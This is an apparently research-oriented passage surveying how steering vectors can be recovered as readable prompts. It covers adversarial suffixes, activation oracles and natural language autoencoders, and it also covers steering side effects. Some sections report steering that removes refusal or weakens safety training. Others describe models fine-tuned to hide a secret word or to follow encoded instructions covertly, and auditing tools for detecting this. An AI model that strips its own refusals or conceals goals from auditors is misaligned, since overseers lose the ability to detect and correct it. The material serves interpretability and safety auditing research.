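| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.0% | 80.0% | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 95.0%; Qwen3-4B: 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0% | 96.7% | Llama-3.2-1B: 95.0% |

On Llama, the suffix worked just as well on new prompts. On the other two models it did about 15 percentage points worse, but these figures are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemma's 22 of 30 runs from 56% to 86%.

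The Gemma suffix produced one German answer in 20 on the larger Gemma-2-9B. That model usually answers in the language a prompt asks for, scoring 92% on this in *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction-following. So the suffix probably doesn't act as an ordinary request for German. It seems to rely on something specific to the smaller model, and may contain little that a person could interpret. Having another model rewrite the suffix into readable text halfway through the search greatly improved transfer to the larger Gemma.

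Melamed and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size. Prompts transferred very well from large models to small ones, but less well from small to large. They also tested 100 prompts found on the chat model Vicuna on models from other companies. GPT-4 gave the top mark to 75 of the answers from Gemini Pro and 36 of those from Claude 3 Haiku. These searches had started from readable guesses, so much of the transfer may be due to ordinary words that survived the search.

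### A prefix instead of a suffix

A prefix can change the activations on the user's text, which a suffix can't do. Akar tested prefixes on Gemma-2-2B with two targets. In one, the vector acts only on the template tokens, as before. In the other, it also acts on the user's text, which is closer to how Mishra and colleagues define steering.

| Where the prefix had to match | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
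|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens only | 16.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| User's text and template tokens | 23.3% | 33.3% | 30.0% |

Suffixes reached 86.7% at strength 2. To match the wider edit, the same prefix has to match many more activations, so one would expect a worse result. But Akar doesn't report how often the steered model answers in German under the wider edit, so the 33.3% could be a poor match to a vector that works well or a good match to one that doesn't.

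### From the suffix back to a vector

Akar also converted the prompts back into steering vectors. For each of the 30 Gemma prompts, Akar subtracted the activations without the suffix from the activations with it, at the template tokens in the four layers. The difference is a recovered steering vector, which Akar added to the activations in place of the suffix. Akar tested each prompt's own recovered vector and the average of all 30.

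| Strength | Each prompt's own vector | Average vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 80.0% |

The recovered vectors produce German, and Akar takes this as support for the equivalence. The average was tested on the same 30 prompts it came from, so we don't know how well it works on new ones.

The 50.0% is surprisingly low, because a prompt's own vector at strength 1 is meant to reproduce the change its suffix made, and the suffixes themselves reached 86.7%. One possible reason is that the model can still attend to the suffix while it writes the answer, whereas the recovered vector acts only at the template tokens. If so, Akar's loss doesn't measure part of the suffix's effect.

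The four edits also overlap. Suppose the suffix has added 3 to a coordinate by layer 10 and a total of 5 by layer 14. Adding 3 at layer 10 and 5 at layer 14 then gives 8 instead of 5. This would make the recovered vector too strong, but doubling its strength improved the results, so the missing attention to the suffix seems the more likely explanation.

Zhu and Zhu prove their match between edits and prompts only for a single attention head, whereas Akar's result is evidence about a whole model's behaviour, for one concept. Akar reports only the rate of German answers. Comparing the directions of the recovered and original vectors would make the evidence stronger. If they were almost the same, the suffix would be making much the same change as the original vector. If not, the difference between them would be a good place to look for side effects that only the suffix has.

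### The missing plain instruction

Akar's thesis uses "Please answer in German" only as a starting point for the search. Akar never scores that prompt unmodified, so we can't tell whether searching 128,000 candidates per prompt produced anything better.

Other work suggests that the instruction might not do well. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, two kinds of plain language instruction averaged 67.7% and 67.3%, compared with 84.5% for difference-of-means steering. In one case, a model answered a Russian prompt in Russian despite being explicitly told to respond in English. *LangFIR* (2026) also compares language steering with prompting alone. In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Llama-3.1-8B answered in the requested language 58% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 79%. These figures are averages over several languages and come from different models, so they don't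 show what Gemma-2-2B would do when asked for German.

If the plain instruction scored well below 26 of 30 on Gemma, the suffixes would have reproduced some of the vector's strength that the instruction lacks. But this result would cover only the listed behaviour. Akar's German test checks only the language of an answer and whether it repeats itself, so a German answer to the wrong question would pass. This is a real risk with a suffix of odd tokens, because the model may read the suffix as part of the user's question. Comparing the suffix answers with the steered ones for relevance, length, formality and accuracy would not require a new search.

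## Getting a matching prompt that a person can read

A suffix of odd tokens can reproduce much of a steering vector's effect even when a reader can learn nothing about that effect from the suffix. Akar describes the suffixes that worked on many prompts at once as mostly uninterpretable. To learn what else a vector does, we need a prompt that people can understand and that the model responds to as they would expect from the wording.

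### Why a prompt that works can mislead

Khashabi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that a prompt's effect can be far from its apparent meaning. They trained soft prompts, which are made of freely chosen vectors, that made a model do one task well even though the real words nearest to those vectors described a different task.

For example, suppose that a soft token makes the model answer in German whenever its first coordinate is above 0.4, and that the vocabulary contains only "German" at (1, 0) and "recipe" at (0, 1). The soft token (0.45, 0.9) then makes the model answer in German. It is 1.05 from "German" and 0.46 from "recipe", so rounding it to the nearest word gives "recipe", which neither describes the effect nor produces it. Akar's soft suffixes also stopped producing German once rounded to real words.

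Searching over real tokens avoids the rounding, but it doesn't favour words that explain the effect. In the earlier example from Melamed and colleagues, a half-garbled string matched the original instruction more closely than GPT-4's fluent guess, but a reader would learn more from the guess.

### Rewriting the suffix

The simplest remedy is to have another language model turn the suffix into ordinary text. Akar tried this with the suffixes that had to work on 20 prompts at once. The rewriting model received the suffix once and had to return a coherent version of the same length. In one variant, the model rewrote the suffix after 125 of the 250 rounds, and the search continued from the new text. In the other, it rewrote the suffix after the last round, and the result was the final prompt. The table shows the share of German answers on 30 new prompts.

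| Model | Rewriting model | No rewrite | Rewrite midway, then more search | Rewrite at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 96.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

Only the last column gives results for a prompt that is still readable. After a midway rewrite, the search can make another 125 swaps, about six for each of the 20 positions, and its loss ignores grammar. Akar concludes from the searches that began with "Please answer in German" that the method doesn't keep the tokens coherent with each other. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the later swaps matter a lot. Rewriting its prompt at the end produced no German answers, but continuing the search after a midway rewrite produced 25 out of 30.

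When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix at the end, each model gave only one fewer German answer out of 30. A good rewriter can therefore keep the listed behaviour. But the thesis doesn't quote any of the rewritten suffixes, so we don't know what else GPT-5.5 kept. If the original suffix contained a few German words, GPT-5.5 may have recognised the theme and written a plain request for German. That request would score well, but we would learn no more from it than from the vector's label.

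The rewriter also works from the suffix, without the vector or any steered answers. It will probably drop tokens it can't interpret, and those could be the ones that reproduce a side effect. To check for this, one could compare the suffix and its rewrite on a wide set of behaviours, not only the language of the answer.

The midway rewrite helped the suffixes work on the larger Gemma-2-9B. The suffix found without a rewrite had produced German in 1 of 20 answers on that model, while the suffixes from both midway rewrites produced it in 30 of 30. A suffix that relies on one model's quirks is unlikely to work on another, so this suggests that the new suffixes contained something closer to an ordinary request for German.

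The rewritten suffixes may not match the vector better, though. The rewrite sharply increased the distance from the steered activations, and by the end of the search that distance was about the same as without a rewrite, yet German answers became more common. With GPT-5.5, the suffix got 29 German answers on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 27 for the vector itself on a different set of 30 prompts. Akar suggests that the restart helped the search explore new suffixes. The rewriter may instead have made the request for German clearer.

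### Writing an instruction from steered answers

A language model can also write the prompt from scratch, using the steered model's answers as evidence. The procedure would be as follows.

1. Put a varied set of questions to the model with and without the vector, and keep both answers to each.
2. Show some of these pairs to a writing model, without the vector's label. Ask for one instruction that would turn the unsteered answers into the steered ones.
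3. Run the unedited model under each proposed instruction and measure its divergence from the steered model on questions that the writing model hasn't seen.
4. Give the writing model the scores and the passages where the gap is largest, and ask for a revision.

The unsteered answers matter because without them the writing model might describe the topics of the questions, or habits that the model has anyway.

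In the earlier example with "Die" and "Sie", the first proposal might be "Answer in German", which leaves a gap mainly at the word for "you". Given that passage, the writing model could propose "Answer in formal German", which closes most of the gap. We can then test each word by deleting it. Deleting "formal" raises the divergence again, so the word describes something the vector does. If the prompt also included "detailed" and deleting it didn't change the divergence, we should leave that word out and not report it as a side effect.

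In Melamed and colleagues' work, GPT-4 also guessed the prompt by reading answers, but it had only one attempt and no scores to learn from, so this is a weak test of the method.

Mishra and colleagues tried something closer to the full procedure with the prompt optimiser GEPA, which typically produced prompts that quoted part of the steered answer. A quotation can help a prompt reproduce the answer it came from, but if the same prompt has to work on 50 unrelated questions, the quotation is useless for the other 49.

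This method can miss effects that are rare or that depend on the question. If the vector adds a warning to 2% of answers, a sample of 50 answers has a 36% chance of containing none. With 200 answers, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the warning appears only in answers about medicine, a larger sample of cookery questions won't reveal it.

Some effects are also easier to describe in a prompt than to produce with one. For example, the writing model may detect that the steered model gets sums wrong and add this to the instruction, but the unedited model may then make different mistakes, or include a statement that it is making them.

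### Activation Oracles

Both of these methods ignore the numbers in the vector when they write the text. Researchers have also trained language models to read activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the activation $v$ enters at the placeholder's position, where the oracle's own activation is $h$:

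$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle then writes its answer like any other language model.

The formula uses only the direction of $v$, so an oracle that reads a steering vector receives the same input whether the strength is 1 or 3. Its answer can't show whether a prompt should ask for "slightly formal" or "extremely formal" German. We would have to determine that afterwards by comparing prompts with the steered model.

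Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples, and training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took 10 GPU-hours. Some examples ask questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" about a conversation in which a system prompt, an instruction at the start, gives the assistant a personality or a constraint. Others ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest ask for the words just before or after the activations. The questions about system prompts are close to what we need, because answering them requires describing an instruction from its effect on the activations.

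A harder test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another task, a model secretly followed encoded instructions in its prompts, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so what it learned was fairly general.

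### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle has to learn from questions whose answers are known. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, can learn mostly from unlabelled activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

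$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to small errors.

Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models to convert between activations and summaries of the text that precedes each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these summaries. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing style from changing too much.

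The reconstruction score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. The score is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs.

The garbled runs show that waywardness can affect descriptions too. The text only has to let the reconstructor recover the activation, so it could work as a code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that English takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder, and argues that training doesn't by itself make the text an explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports related work by Chalnev, in which a description was enough to pick out the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this as evidence mainly "that the cycle is working,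 not that the descriptions are good".

The starting point also matters, because training alone doesn't seem to ensure sensible descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a comparison in which a judge model rated 7.6% of one NLA's claims as plausible, but only 0.7% of the claims from an NLA trained from a deliberately implausible starting point.

There is also evidence that the reconstructions rely on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. If the descriptions were a code that depended on exact wording, these changes would have made the reconstructions much worse.

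They also used the reconstructor to turn an edit to a description into a steering vector. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits, carrots and a rhyme with "habit". They changed these to mice, cheese and a rhyme with "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the activation. This had the expected effect about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

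### What a description of a steering vector contains

These methods mostly learn from whole activations, while a steering vector is a difference between activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can describe the results of such arithmetic. They began with word analogies, such as adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man". At the word's position, the NLAs for four models mentioned the expected fourth word in 80–87% of descriptions, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

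This is an easier case than a steering vector. Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves one copy of whatever all activations have in common, whereas a steering vector is a plain difference, so the common part cancels out. Blasi Núñez and colleagues expect plain differences to be unfamiliar to an NLA for this reason.

They also tested plain differences, using models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same neutral text, and had the NLA describe the result. At the best positions, the description revealed the secret word for most of the models. The best positions came before the user's text, where the activation doesn't depend on what the user asks. At other positions, the word appeared much less often.

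Further training on differences, now with a reward bonus for naming the right word, helped Qwen2.5-7B more than Gemma-3-12B. On seven secret words not used in training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

The NLA did somewhat worse than an Activation Oracle at identifying broader changes in behaviour. An auditing model used each tool's output to work out what kind of bad advice a Qwen model had learned to give. On a scale from 1 to 5, its reports averaged 3.18 with the oracle and 2.67 with the NLA. An auditor that could only question the models scored 1.80.

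Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested ordinary steering vectors. They built vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages. They scaled each vector to the length of a typical activation at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and added it at that layer as the model processed 48 web documents. They then used an NLA to describe the activations at layer 24, and a judge model to decide whether the description was noticeably about the concept. They left out the vector for xylophones because it didn't make the model produce text about xylophones.

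The NLA named the concept more often when it read activations from layer 12 or 18, although it was trained on layer 24. A version that reads 28 layers at once was also more sensitive to the added vectors than the standard one. Bazzani and Mossing present the rates in charts, so the ordering is clearer than the exact values.

The NLA in this test read activations, not the vector by itself. These activations also contained information about the document and had passed through 12 further layers. This could help us, because they include some of what the model does with the vector. But the judge checked only for the concept that each vector was supposed to represent, so a description could pass the test and still omit every side effect.

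Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description includes side effects either. The made-up vector (3, 0, 1), which pushes strongly towards German and slightly towards formality, has a squared length of 10. A description that captured only the German part would correspond to (3, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. It would account for 90% of the squared length but omit the push towards formality, the only part we didn't already know about.

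*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains models on directions, which removes the mismatch between whole activations and directions. The directions come from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of components. A judge compares the models' description of each component with a published one. But a steering vector with side effects may be a mixture of several things, while each component is meant to represent only one.

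### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific ones. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

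Wrong details are harder to catch in a description of a steering vector than in a description of a document, because there is no original text to check them against. One option is to apply the vector to many different texts, describe the activations with and without it, and keep only the claims that repeatedly appear with the vector and not without it.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues show why the comparison is necessary. Their NLA often mentioned "book", and less often "song", whichever secret word the model was hiding. It therefore appeared to have found the secret word in the two models that were hiding "book" and "song".

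Bazzani and Mossing reduced the NLA's false claims by briefly training it with a judge that rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised false ones. This also made the NLA less sensitive to steering, probably because the steered concept isn't in the text, so naming it resembles a false claim. Training an NLA to keep to the text may therefore make it worse at reporting what a steering vector has added.

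An oracle can also give the same answer for two vectors that steer the model differently. *Dreaming Vectors*, a LessWrong post about a short, informal project with Gemma-2-9B, used gradient descent to build vectors that made an oracle give a chosen one-word answer with over 99% probability. When asked for five animals, Gemma named a sparrow, a robin and three other birds with one "bird" vector. With another vector for which the oracle also answered "bird", Gemma named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. The post describes its results as inconsistent, and vectors optimized to produce a chosen answer don't show how often an oracle misreads ordinary ones.

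In the same project, the author built a vector to make the oracle say that the user was a man. When added to Gemma, the vector produced a list of men's clothing in Dutch. The change of language was a side effect that even a correct answer from the oracle couldn't reveal, because the question was only about gender. An open question such as "What would this make the assistant do?" would at least allow the oracle to mention it.

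### From a description to a prompt

An NLA's description has to be rewritten as an instruction, because a chat model given the description after a user's question might comment on it instead of following it. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, one description in the work by Blasi Núñez and colleagues began "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". This could become "Write like a blogger and recommend unusual investments", but the rewriting can lose or add content, as it can with a suffix.

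We could ask an oracle what instruction the assistant seems to have received, but the wording of the question affects the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. They also found invented answers from oracles harder to recognise, because an oracle can use details from the question to make up a plausible story.

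Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn edited descriptions into vectors, but neither they nor Bazzani and Mossing give descriptions to the unedited model as prompts. Their tests therefore measure how often a description names a concept, not how well it would replace the vector. They already have the vectors and descriptions needed to test replacement. The test would involve turning each description into an instruction, running the unedited Qwen model with it, and measuring the divergence from the steered model. An instruction containing only the concept's name would be the baseline.

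Running the description would also help expose invented details. Suppose the description of a German vector mentions a formal letter about an insurance claim. The unedited model might write about insurance when given the full instruction, even though the steered model doesn't. If deleting "insurance" improves the match and deleting "formal" makes it worse, we have evidence that the insurance was invented but the formality is a real effect of the vector.

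We can run this comparison on any text, so we don't have to choose between the methods. The candidates can include a rewritten suffix, an instruction based on steered answers and an edited description, and the writing model can combine parts of them.

### A round-trip check

We usually don't know a vector's side effects in advance, so we can't tell whether a readable prompt has missed one. A round-trip check avoids this problem by starting from a known instruction.

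1. Choose an instruction with two parts, such as "Answer in German and address the reader formally."
2. Build a steering vector from activations with and without this instruction.
3. Measure both behaviours in the steered model.
4. Recover a prompt from the vector or the steered answers, without using the original instruction.
5. Compare the recovered prompt with the original, and compare the behaviour under each with the steered model's.

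The second step needs some care, because many sources give weak vectors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compared sources for 20 steering targets, such as mentioning cats, using many emojis or refusing. It tested three instruction-tuned models and used the best layer and strength for each source. The table shows average success rates, with the four families of targets weighted equally.

| Text used to build the vector | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
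|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The strongest vectors came from the point just before the model starts its answer. Answers that showed the behaviour were a poor source of vectors on their own. The paper concludes that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains.

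This suits a round trip because the best source in the table contains the original instruction and no answer. An answer's length, tone and topic could end up in the vector. Adding three worked examples to the instruction made the vectors even stronger in all three models, but the examples would cause the same problem. The paper also subtracts the activation for the same ending without the target instruction or examples. This removes much of what comes from the question and the chat format, so the vector we want mainly reflects the instruction.

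Even the best source in the table succeeded less than half the time on average, so the third step is necessary. The recovered prompt should match what the vector does, which may be only part of what the original instruction specified. Suppose the steered model answers in German 90% of the time and uses formal address in 50% of those answers, the same share as under "Answer in German". The vector has then lost the formal-address part of the instruction, so the method should return "Answer in German" rather than the full instruction.

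Wording is also a poor measure of success because a prompt can share only a few words with the original and still have almost the same effect. For example, "Write to the reader as a German bank would" could produce nearly the same answers. "Answer in German and address the reader informally" uses almost all of the original's words but gets the second part wrong. A judge can decide whether the recovered text mentions each part of the original, and the divergence between the prompted model and the steered model measures how closely the text reproduces the steering.

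The check also needs vectors without the second part. Suppose the method returns "formal" for 12 of 20 vectors that make the model more formal, a 60% success rate. If it also returns "formal" for 9 of 20 vectors that don't, most of that success could come from a tendency to describe German as formal. The same comparison showed that "book" and "song" were frequent guesses.

Earlier work has tested parts of the round trip between prompts and vectors. Akar converted a suffix into a vector that also produced German answers, though less often than the suffix itself. Blasi Núñez and colleagues started with a known secret word and looked for it in descriptions of activation differences. Completing the check for steering vectors would require running the recovered text on the unedited model and scoring both parts of the instruction.

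Vectors built from an instruction are probably the easiest to convert, since we know a short text describing the intended behaviour exists. But most vectors that people want to audit come from pairs of example texts, and their side effects may come from accidental differences between the examples. A harder version of the check would be to build the vector from English answers and deliberately, slightly more formal German ones, then see whether "formal" appears in the recovered prompt.

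## Side effects found by testing steered models directly

Looking for side effects with a prompt is only worthwhile if steering vectors have side effects that their creators missed. Running steered models on tests unrelated to the vector's purpose can reveal such effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) distinguishes a vector's efficacy, how well it changes the target property, from its specificity, how well it leaves everything else unchanged. Specificity includes whether the model keeps unrelated abilities, still refuses harmful requests, and stays safe when given prompts designed to break its safeguards.

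Researchers have studied whether steering vectors produce the intended behaviour much more than whether they change anything else. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, an Alignment Forum post, steering vectors tend to make models perform worse, often by a lot, and many papers either don't measure this or underestimate it. The list of behaviours a vector is known to change may therefore be short because nobody tested for others.

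### Separating targeted from untargeted changes

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested for a wide range of side effects. Their benchmark, first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, combines 18 datasets in nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy. They steered models towards five goals:

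- complying with harmful requests
- making fewer claims that contradict a supplied text
- making fewer unsupported claims
- agreeing less with toxic statements about groups of people
- stereotyping less in multiple-choice questions

For each goal, they treated the datasets that measure it as targeted and the rest as untargeted. Let $y_d$ be the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1, and $y'_d$ the steered model's score. With $T$ for the targeted datasets and $U$ for the untargeted ones, the two measures are

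$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d},\qquad \text{entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{d\in U}(y'_d-y_d)^2}$$

Raising a targeted score from 0.8 to 0.9 gives an effectiveness of 50%, because it closes half of the remaining gap to 1. Entanglement uses the raw changes, so small changes in scores that were already near 1 aren't exaggerated.

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also hides which scores changed and in which direction. For example, the entanglement is 0.1 whether four untargeted scores change by 0, 0, 0 and −0.2 or all four rise by 0.1. A prompt could therefore have the same entanglement as a vector but different side effects, so we have to compare the scores one by one.

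Siu and colleagues tested five methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three add a vector. CAA adds a difference of means built from multiple-choice questions, while PCA and LAT add directions along which activations, or the differences between them, vary most. The other two, DIM and ACE, also compute a difference of means but remove that direction from the activations. The amount they remove depends on how much of the direction each activation contains, so it varies from token to token.

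The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement when the goal was to remove refusal. The paper gives no ratio for DIM on Gemma.

| Method | Edit | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Removes a direction | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| DIM | Removes a direction | – | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| CAA | Adds a vector | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| PCA | Adds a vector | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
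| LAT | Adds a vector | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 |

Removing a direction worked much better on refusal than adding one. The added vectors had little effect on refusal compared with their effect on everything else, and a negative ratio means they moved the model away from the goal. Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1 and tried only whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, so the added vectors may have been small compared with the activations. Their refusal results therefore mostly describe removing a direction, which is a different kind of edit from adding the constant vectors we want to convert into prompts.

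### Which behaviours changed

Steering affected social behaviours the most, lowering scores by up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. On average, steering changed social behaviours and moral or political judgement by more than 10% in Llama and by about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%.

The small effect on reasoning seems to conflict with *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, in which vectors applied to the whole sequence ruined the models' arithmetic. Siu and colleagues probably found a smaller effect partly because they discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. They also limited answers to 64 tokens and asked for immediate responses, so errors had little chance to build up over a long calculation.

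*Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, also reports mild effects on general knowledge. It compares eight steering vectors designed to reduce social biases with prompting, fine-tuning and a method called Self-Debias. Steering had the smallest effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a prompt can have side effects that a vector with the same goal lacks.

The side effects in the benchmark also depended on the model. Removing refusal made Llama much worse on explicit bias and commonsense morality, but hardly changed Qwen on either. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Steering to reduce contradictions of a supplied text shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

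Even in one model, two vectors with the same purpose had opposite side effects. Siu and colleagues made one vector with PCA and another with CAA to reduce Llama's unsupported claims. The PCA vector also made Llama contradict supplied texts less often, while the CAA vector made it contradict them more often. A prompt such as "Only state facts you are sure of" has one effect on contradictions, so it can't match both vectors. We need to know more than the vectors' purpose to choose between them.

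Among the more stable patterns, removing refusal affected social behaviours more than anything else in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But GPT-4o, which judged these behaviours, agrees only moderately well with people (average kappa 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each of these tests also has only about 110 questions. Siu and colleagues recommend treating the social results as trends, not precise measurements.

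Steering towards one goal can also undo unrelated safety training, and *Rogue Scalpel* reports that even vectors for harmless concepts can weaken refusals.

### A good overall score can hide a side effect

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The vectors suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. The paper reports that aggregate scores hid this difference.

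For example, suppose we measure bias as the share of stereotypical answers among those that are either stereotypical or counter-stereotypical.

| | Stereotypical | Counter-stereotypical | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Vector that works as intended | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| Vector that suppresses unrelated answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Both vectors bring the bias score to 50%, which looks balanced, but the second leaves as many stereotypical answers as before. If we compared only the bias score, the prompt "Avoid stereotypes" could appear to match the second vector when it does what the first one does.

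Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning compresses the activations into fewer directions, which makes it harder to change one behaviour without affecting others. If this hypothesis is right, a vector that is precise in a purely pretrained model may be much less precise after instruction tuning.

### Inputs on which a vector acts in reverse

In 2024, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* measured how often vectors have the opposite of their listed effect, using 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The researchers added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how the difference between the two answers' logits changed. On some inputs, including almost half of those in several datasets, the difference moved in the wrong direction as the strength increased.

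Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was option A, others when it was B, and most worked better when it was "Yes" than "No". The researchers had randomised the order of the options when they built the vectors, so an imbalance in the examples can't explain this. Much of the variation remained unexplained in many datasets.

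The choice of source prompt doesn't seem to explain the reversals either, since *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found them with all seven prompt types it tested.

A steering vector is harder to replace with a prompt when its effect reverses on some questions. For example, a vector might make a model more agreeable when the agreeable answer is option B but less agreeable when it is option A. A matching prompt would have to mention the option labels, and nobody would think to include them without looking at the results for each question.

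The 2024 study also found that a vector's effectiveness depended mostly on the dataset and was similar in both models. Siu and colleagues found large differences between models, but they also measured untargeted behaviours. A vector's main effect may therefore be more consistent across models than its side effects.

### Side effects that come from the concept

A prompt that asks only for the listed behaviour can produce the same side effects as the vector if the model links that behaviour to them. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* by deliberately creating such links. They generated 1,000 documents about each of three fictitious characters, mixed each set with ordinary web text, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each mixture. One character loves owls and acacia trees, another studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and the third explains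 science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their friends.

After this training, the models didn't express any character's second behaviour when tested without further intervention. Hahm and colleagues then built vectors for only the first behaviours, in four steps.

1. They wrote five system prompts that asked for the behaviour and five that asked for a contrasting one, such as preferring eagles to owls, or for a refusal.
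2. They sampled 500 responses under each group of prompts and had another model discard those that didn't follow their prompt.
3. They ran the remaining responses through the trained model, averaged the activations over the response tokens, and took the difference between the two groups.
4. They added the resulting vector at one layer, to the last token at every step of generation. They tried all 32 layers and a range of strengths.

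They then asked the model steered with the owl vector about its favourite tree. For comparison, they gave the same trained model system prompts that asked it to prefer owls but didn't mention trees. The table shows how often the second behaviour appeared. The last column, explained below, is for vectors with the direction of the second behaviour removed.

| Behaviour requested | Second behaviour | Prompting: average of three prompts (range) | Steering: best setting | Steering after removal: best setting |
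|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% (45–73%) | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% (21–62%) | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 45% (37–59%) | 70% | 60% |

All three links appeared under both prompting and steering. In the original Qwen3.5-9B, which hadn't seen the documents, neither method ever produced the second behaviour. This is direct evidence that a prompt can share a vector's side effect without mentioning it. For example, we couldn't learn about the tree preference from reading the prompt about owls, but we could find it by asking the prompted model for its favourite tree.

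We can't tell from these figures whether steering or prompting has the stronger side effect. Each prompt was tested on 100 responses, while the steering figures come from the best of many settings, each tested on only ten responses. If 30 settings each had a true rate of 40% and their results were independent, at least one would reach 70% about four times in five. We can be much more confident that the effect exists than about how large it is, because the same search in the original model found nothing.

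The side effects also appeared only in limited ranges of layers and strengths. Each of the three vectors produced its listed behaviour 100% of the time at some settings, but these were not necessarily the settings where its side effect was most common. An audit therefore needs to test the exact layer and strength that people will use.

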